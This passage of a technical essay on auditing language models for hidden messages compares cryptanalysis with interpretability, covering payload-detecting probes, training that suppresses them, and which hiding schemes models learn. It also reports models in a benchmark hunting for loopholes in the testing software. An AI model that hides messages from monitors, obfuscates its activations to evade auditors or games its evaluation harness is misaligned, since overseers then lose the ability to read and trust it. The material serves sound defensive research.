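| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | From embeddings | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The probe detected six of the eight fine-tuned models and missed the two fully fine-tuned versions of Ministral. Bit probes detected only three of the eight.

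Westphal and colleagues' control doesn't quite work as intended because its mask, unlike the key of a one-time pad, depends on the message. There are only 456,976 four-letter secrets, so someone who knows the hyperplanes could calculate the masked bits for each one and look up the answer. The text therefore still contains the secret. The experiment shows that probes work on a payload that the ordinary decoding method can't read, but it can't show that they work when the text holds no recoverable information.

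To use these probes, a defender needs the model's weights, a few hundred example secrets and preferably the original base model. If secrets are unusually easy to read from the fine-tuned model's activations, the model probably carries a payload, but the probe doesn't reveal which tokens stand for 1. A probe trained on four-letter secrets might also miss a model that hides something else, such as customers' names.

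The base model is also an imperfect comparison, because a defender wants to tell malicious fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. A harmlessly fine-tuned model that had learned to attend more to labelled fields in its prompt might also score above its base. Testing the probe on several harmlessly fine-tuned models would show how often it raises a false alarm.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues found in *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) that further training can suppress the probe signal. Restricting the test prompts to a single sentence template restored it in all five models they studied.

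### Which hiding schemes models learn

*StegoBench* tests whether fine-tuning can teach language models 18 published schemes for hiding messages in text, which include replacing words with synonyms, changing sentence structure and controlling the overall distribution of the text. The models reliably learned schemes that required only local choices between tokens. The two most successful schemes, both based on word choice, had bit error rates of 0.7 to 3.2 percent and 0.2 to 1.7 percent. Schemes that required control over structure or distribution were much less reliable, and several broke down during training. Larger models had no clear advantage.

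These results are fairly encouraging for codebreakers. When each bit depends on one local choice, every word is a separate labelled example, so an analyst can study the rule one position at a time. A scheme that spread each bit over a whole paragraph would give far fewer examples from the same amount of text.

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes an alternative to fine-tuning an existing model. Its system adds a few trainable layers to a fixed language model and aims to produce text that is statistically identical to the model's normal output. If it fully succeeded, counting words by position would reveal nothing, but a defender who inspected the model could still notice the extra layers.

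## Cryptanalysis and mechanistic interpretability compared

A defender can count words by position in published text, but has to open the model to notice extra layers. In general, cryptanalysis works from the signals that an encoder sends, and mechanistic interpretability from the network that sends them. They need different access and data, and they fail for different reasons:

| Family | Method | Access needed | Data needed, with an example | What it returns | When it fails |
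| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptanalysis | Statistical tests | Signals alone | A few answers, for an odd/even code that hides lowercase ASCII | Detection | The text has normal statistics, or is odd for a harmless reason |
| Cryptanalysis | Imitating the training | Public messages and the training rule | One exchange between tree parity machines | The key | The rule doesn't pull different starting weights together |
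| Cryptanalysis | Known-plaintext analysis | Signals with their meanings | Two coin flips for the letters R and L; perhaps 10,000 messages for a hyperplane | Messages, and the rule if the analyst knows its form | Every message has a fresh key, or the analyst lists the wrong meanings |
| Cryptanalysis | Differential analysis | An encoder that accepts chosen inputs | 512 pairs for the AES network; three photographs for the image translator | A key, or part of the rule | The same change has different effects on different inputs |
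| Cryptanalysis | Linear analysis and elimination | Known pairs, or one message under many keys | Twenty ciphertexts for an 8-bit CryptoNet cipher | Leaks, and the whole rule if the code is linear | Every bias is too small, or there are too many sums to test |
| Cryptanalysis | Building a substitute | Inputs, outputs and knowledge of the cipher | 10 million ciphertext pairs for the Speck network | The information that the network uses | A different calculation gives the same answers |
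| Interpretability | Linear probe | Activations | 800 labelled answers for a hidden payload | Detection, and sometimes messages | Training has suppressed the trace, or the network ignores what the probe finds |
| Interpretability | Logit lens | Activations and the output layer | One transcript of ROT-13 reasoning | Approximate messages | The network doesn't represent its message in words |
| Interpretability | Activation patching | Control over activations | Power recordings from a masked chip | What the output depends on | There are too many combinations of components to test |
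| Interpretability | Reading the weights | Weights | No messages at all, for CryptoNet | The rule | The network is too large to read |

CryptoNet is the only learned encoding in the table whose whole rule was recovered from its weights, and its designers had built it to be readable. The fullest explanations of other networks drew on both families of methods. For example, interpreting the grid in the activations of the network that attacks masked chips required a cryptographer's knowledge of masking.

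### Changing an input and patching an activation

Differential analysis and activation patching both change one thing and record what follows. To compare them precisely, split a network into two parts, where h turns the input x into activations and g turns the activations into the output. A patch adds some difference δ to the activations, and the researcher measures

g(h(x) + δ) − g(h(x))

If the patch is at the input, h does nothing, and the measurement is exactly a differential analysis with real numbers. If the patch is deeper in the network, the measurement is a differential analysis of g alone.

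A codebreaker, however, keeps the whole distribution of output differences because it may help identify the key, while a patching experiment often reports only the average change in one score, such as the probability of "Paris". An average can hide an effect. Suppose a network multiplies a message bit by a key bit, where each bit is −1 or 1. Reversing the message bit changes the output by 2 under half of the keys and by −2 under the other half, so the average change is zero. An analyst who kept the key fixed would see the effect.

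Patching can also create states that no ordinary input would produce. In the AES network, the outputs of two units, ReLU(x − k) and ReLU(k − x), add up to x ⊕ k. The units give 0 and 1 when x = 0 and k = 1, and 1 and 0 when x = 1 and k = 0. If a researcher runs the network on the first input but overwrites ReLU(x − k) with the 1 from the second, the output is 2, which isn't a bit. Codebreakers who compare two real messages never have this problem. Their closest equivalent to patching is fault analysis, in which an attacker disturbs a chip or program partway through an encryption and studies the faulty output.

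### Known pairs and probes

Training a probe and carrying out a known-plaintext attack both involve collecting labelled examples, fitting a rule and testing it on new examples. If the probe reads the signal itself, the two methods are the same. For instance, estimating Westphal and colleagues' secret hyperplane from token embeddings is both a known-plaintext attack and a way of training a linear probe.

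Most probes read activations rather than text, and activations may contain the message before the network has encoded it. In that case, a successful probe shows that the network has the information, which is unsurprising if the message was in the prompt, but not that the text carries the message. A successful known-plaintext attack does show that the text carries it.

In principle, activations are a better place to look for a hidden message than the signal itself. The network computes the signal from its activations, with at most some random word choice added, so the signal can't contain more information about the message than the activations do. But a linear probe may fail to extract that information. For example, if the message bit is the exclusive-or of a ciphertext bit and a key bit in the same layer, a probe fitted by least squares learns nothing, while Gaussian elimination modulo 2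 finds the rule from a few examples. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no hidden message.

### Two meanings of "linear"

"Linear" means different things in the two fields because cryptanalysts add bits modulo 2, while interpretability researchers add real numbers. Exclusive-or is therefore linear only in the cryptanalyst's sense. A majority vote of three bits can be computed exactly by comparing their ordinary sum with a threshold, but the best linear approximation modulo 2 is correct for only six of the eight inputs.

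Writing each bit as a sign, +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, reconciles the two meanings. Exclusive-or then becomes multiplication, and a mask that selects bits 0, 2 and 3 becomes the product of three signs. There are 2ⁿ such products for n bits. Training a linear probe on all of them would amount to a complete linear analysis. If the messages were random, each product's weight would be exactly twice the bias of the corresponding approximation. An ordinary probe on the same bits receives only the n single signs, so it covers only the masks that select one bit.

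So linear directions correspond exactly to linear approximations when the mask has one bit or the probe receives the products. For the directions researchers usually look for in a network, the correspondence is only an analogy. The products are uncorrelated over random messages, so an analyst can measure each weight separately. But directions in activation space often overlap because of superposition, so a probe for one concept may respond to another.

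### A small Walsh transform

The calculation that finds all these weights is the *Walsh–Hadamard transform*. For a function f that turns n bits into one, its value at a mask a is

W(a) = sum over all inputs x of (−1)^(f(x) ⊕ a·x)

where a·x is the exclusive-or of the input bits that the mask selects. Each term is +1 if f(x) agrees with this sum and −1 if it doesn't. W(a) is therefore the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. An entry in the linear approximation table is the number of agreements minus half the number of inputs, which is W(a)/2. Each column of the table is therefore the Walsh transform of one Boolean function, divided by two.

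Take the product x₁x₂, which is the only nonlinear part of the lowest output bit of the PRESENT S-box. It has four possible inputs and four masks:

| Bits in the mask | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| x₁ | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| x₂ | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

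The full output bit is x₀ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₁x₂. Adding the linear part x₀ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ moves these values to other masks without changing their size. The value for the empty mask moves to 1101, or D, and the other three move to F, 9 and B. The S-box has sixteen inputs instead of four, so every value is four times as large. Dividing by two gives +4 in rows D, F and 9 and −4 in row B, which are the only nonzero entries in column 1 of the linear approximation table.

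The transform loses no information, since an analyst can rebuild the function from its values. The squares of W(a)/2ⁿ always add up to 1, so every function has a nonzero correlation with at least one mask. Here the four nonzero values are each 1/2 or −1/2, and their squares add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1. A good cipher resists linear analysis by spreading small correlations over a huge number of masks. An encoder with only 20 input bits has few enough masks for a complete search. If the analyst can record one output bit for each of the roughly one million inputs, a fast version of the transform tests every mask with about 21 million additions.

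### Fourier components in trained networks

The Walsh transform is the Fourier transform for exclusive-or, which is addition modulo 2 on each bit. The Fourier transform for addition modulo a larger number uses sine and cosine waves, and networks can learn to calculate with them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it did so.

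The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then uses standard trigonometric identities to combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. With one value of k, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer.

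Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to the weights and activations. They then tested the explanation by removing components. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but it did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95 percent of frequencies instead. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the network uses these components.

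If the modulus is 2 and k is 1, the circle has two points, and cos(wa) is +1 when a is 0 and −1 when a is 1. These values are the signs in the Walsh transform and the cosines of CryptoNet's two angles, 0 and half a turn. Coutinho and colleagues built this representation into CryptoNet, while the network that added modulo 113 learned the equivalent in training.

Later work showed that this algorithm isn't universal. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other group operations, such as combining permutations. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that even for modular addition, networks learned different mechanisms under different training settings. Simple networks without attention used every distinct frequency, while transformers used far fewer.

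Multiplication modulo a prime was harder to explain, because the networks appeared to use all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this was an artefact of using the transform that suits addition. With the transform that suits multiplication, only a few components remained, and the algorithm became readable. The network turns multiplication into addition with discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

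Like a cryptanalyst, an analyst of a learned encoding must choose whether to subtract two outputs or combine them by exclusive-or. With the wrong operation, a simple code can look like noise. So a flat spectrum or difference table is evidence only that the code has no simple structure under that operation.

### The encoder is in the weights

A model that encodes its messages must contain the encoder, because its weights and input determine everything it writes, apart from any randomness or keys that come from outside. If the model later reads its encoded messages, the weights must also contain a way to use them. An auditor who has the weights can therefore analyze a working program instead of having to break an unknown cipher from intercepted messages.

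Cryptographers know this situation from "white-box" software, which they have designed since 2002 to keep a key secret from the person whose device runs it, for example in an app that decrypts paid video. The usual design builds the key into a network of lookup tables. It scrambles the output of each table with a random one-to-one mapping, and the next table undoes the scrambling.

In 2016, Bos and Michiels, of the chipmaker NXP, and two colleagues introduced an attack called *differential computation analysis*. For AES, it works as follows:

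1. The analyst runs the program on many known messages and records what it reads from memory and writes to it.
2. They guess one byte of the key and calculate, for each message, one bit that AES would produce inside the cipher if the guess were right.
3. They check whether any recorded bit is correlated with the calculated one. The correct guess usually gives the strongest correlation.
4. They repeat this for the other key bytes.

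A 16-byte key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the program arranges its tables. Bos and Michiels overstate the attack's success when they write that it extracted the keys from all publicly available white-box programs. Rivain and Wang's *Analysis and Improvement of Differential Computation Attacks against Internally-Encoded White-Box Implementations* mentions a public AES program that the attack had failed to break before their work.

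Rivain and Wang also explained when the attack works. They measure correlation with the same sum as the Walsh transform, but replace the masked bit with the bit the analyst calculates. If a table has as many input bits as output bits, a random one-to-one scrambling removes every trace of the key. The analyst therefore needs a value that depends on more message bits than it contains, such as four bits of an S-box output that depend on eight message bits. Ciphers mix their bits thoroughly, so such values always appear within the first few rounds.

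The improved attack looks for collisions. Because the scrambling is one-to-one, two messages give the same scrambled value exactly when they give the same internal value. The analyst only has to check whether recorded values match, and never has to unscramble them. On one public program, this attack took about 60 recorded runs, compared with about 1,800 for the original.

This record supports the white-box argument, because people designed these programs to resist inspection and analysts still extracted the keys. A network whose training never rewarded resisting inspection should leak at least as much. But the analysts already knew that the programs computed AES and only had to find the key. An auditor of a learned encoder has no specification from which to calculate the expected bits, and has to guess what the network might be computing.

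Testing more guesses also makes chance correlations more likely. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 values per token, or 131,072 in all. If these values varied independently, at least one would typically have a correlation of about 0.14 with any given guess over 1,000 runs, purely by chance. Auditors should therefore confirm a promising correlation on new runs. They could also use the collision idea by guessing which quantity a group of activations represents and checking whether the activations are similar whenever that quantity is the same. This could work even if they didn't know how the network represents the quantity.

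### Outside keys, obfuscation and unfamiliar concepts

An auditor who runs a model may be able to break a one-time pad by controlling the source of its key and making the model reuse one. This partly answers the objection to the white-box argument that a pad with an outside key leaves nothing to find in the text or the weights. Similarly, Bos and Michiels point out that random masks, the usual protection in hardware, don't directly carry over to white-box software because the attacker can switch off the source of randomness. Controlling the key's source doesn't help with text that the model wrote earlier under keys that nobody recorded, so the objection stands for old logs.

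Obfuscation is a less certain defence, and so far it has mostly just delayed attackers. Cryptographers have proved that no general method can hide the workings of every program, but the proof doesn't rule out hiding particular ones. At the 2017 WhibOx contest, attackers broke all 94 white-box AES programs submitted, and the strongest lasted 28 days. Some entries in the 2019 contest survived until it ended, but researchers later broke the three winners.

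A network could learn to obfuscate its activations if training penalised readable ones. Further training has already suppressed one payload probe's signal, though a different set of prompts restored it. Large networks are hard to read even without any pressure to obfuscate, and this is the more immediate obstacle.

The third difficulty is that the contents of a code may not correspond to any human concept. The quantity cos(2π × 14a/113) has no everyday name, and Nanda and colleagues found it because the network's activity was periodic, not because they were looking for it. The white-box record is least helpful here. An analyst could still establish which messages produce the same signal and how the model's answer changes when one signal replaces another. That might be enough to predict the model's behavior, but it wouldn't translate the model's reasoning into English.

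### AI agents as cryptanalysts

Nobody seems to have published a full differential or linear analysis of a code that a language model invented. Researchers supplied many of the most closely studied codes themselves, such as ROT-13 and the hyperplane rule. Some codes that emerged in training, such as a coin code that used R for heads and L for tails, were simple enough to read without such an analysis. The closest work is probably Skaf and colleagues' test with wrong letters in the coin code.

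Another reason may be the amount of skilled work involved. Networks trained on the same game can develop different codes, so an analyst may have to start again with each network, and few people have the training to do this. AI agents are now greatly reducing the work that such custom analysis requires of people.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that language models struggled with all but the easiest ciphers. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) tested five models on 191 real schemes, most of them entries in US government competitions. An agent receives a scheme's source code and must submit a program that breaks the scheme under fresh keys. If the task has only two possible answers, so that a program could succeed by guessing, the program must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials.

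The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that have known practical attacks. They broke 14 of the other 142 at full strength, but only two of those had a genuine design flaw. One was SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices. When a message and its accompanying data are both empty, the affected version of SpoC skips an initial scrambling step. Two models independently noticed that two chosen queries would therefore reveal the scheme's full internal state, which an attacker could use to calculate the key. Nobody appears to have reported this attack before.

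Some of the other successes could have come from memory, since the attacks were already in the literature. Fluri and colleagues checked this with the signature scheme AIMer, whose efficient attack appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs. Several models recovered its secret when they could query it under enough different public settings, and none used the published attack's main method. When models failed on the 49 easier schemes, they had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time while writing the program.

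Agents have also used known-plaintext attacks on historical ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account by the website Crypto Cellar Research, in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra to try the site's unbroken Enigma messages. The model chose one, guessed that the text contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row, wrote software to search for a matching key, and found one. In a comment on the post, Frode Weierud adds that Claude Opus 5 helped break another message, 63 letters long, by guessing a common signature.

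Modern ciphers cost more to attack. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found, for roughly $100,000, an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, called the result noteworthy but unsurprising and no threat to AES. By November, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, had obtained thirteen practical results on reduced versions of the hash function Keccak and on hashing with AES. One solved a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years. The AI models they used cost less than $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. In December, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical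 problems behind online encryption.

Checking an attack can now take longer than finding it. The model found the seven-round AES attack in a week, but the attack is far too slow to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic could check an attack on 13 rounds of the cipher LEA much more easily, because it recovers a key in under an hour and anyone can see whether the key is right. Liu and colleagues had agents aim for attacks small enough to run so that they could be checked in the same way.

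Learned encodings have no specification, but many would allow a similar check. An agent could write its proposed rule as a program that predicts the signal for any message, and the auditor could compare its predictions with the signals the network sends. The agent shouldn't have access to the test messages. In the experiments by Fluri and colleagues, most models that had concluded a full-strength scheme was secure spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software.

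An auditor who has only a log of encoded text has no predictions to compare. This hardly matters with Enigma, because only the right key produces readable German. An agent that decodes a model's private shorthand can confirm its reading in the same way only if the plaintext is a human language.
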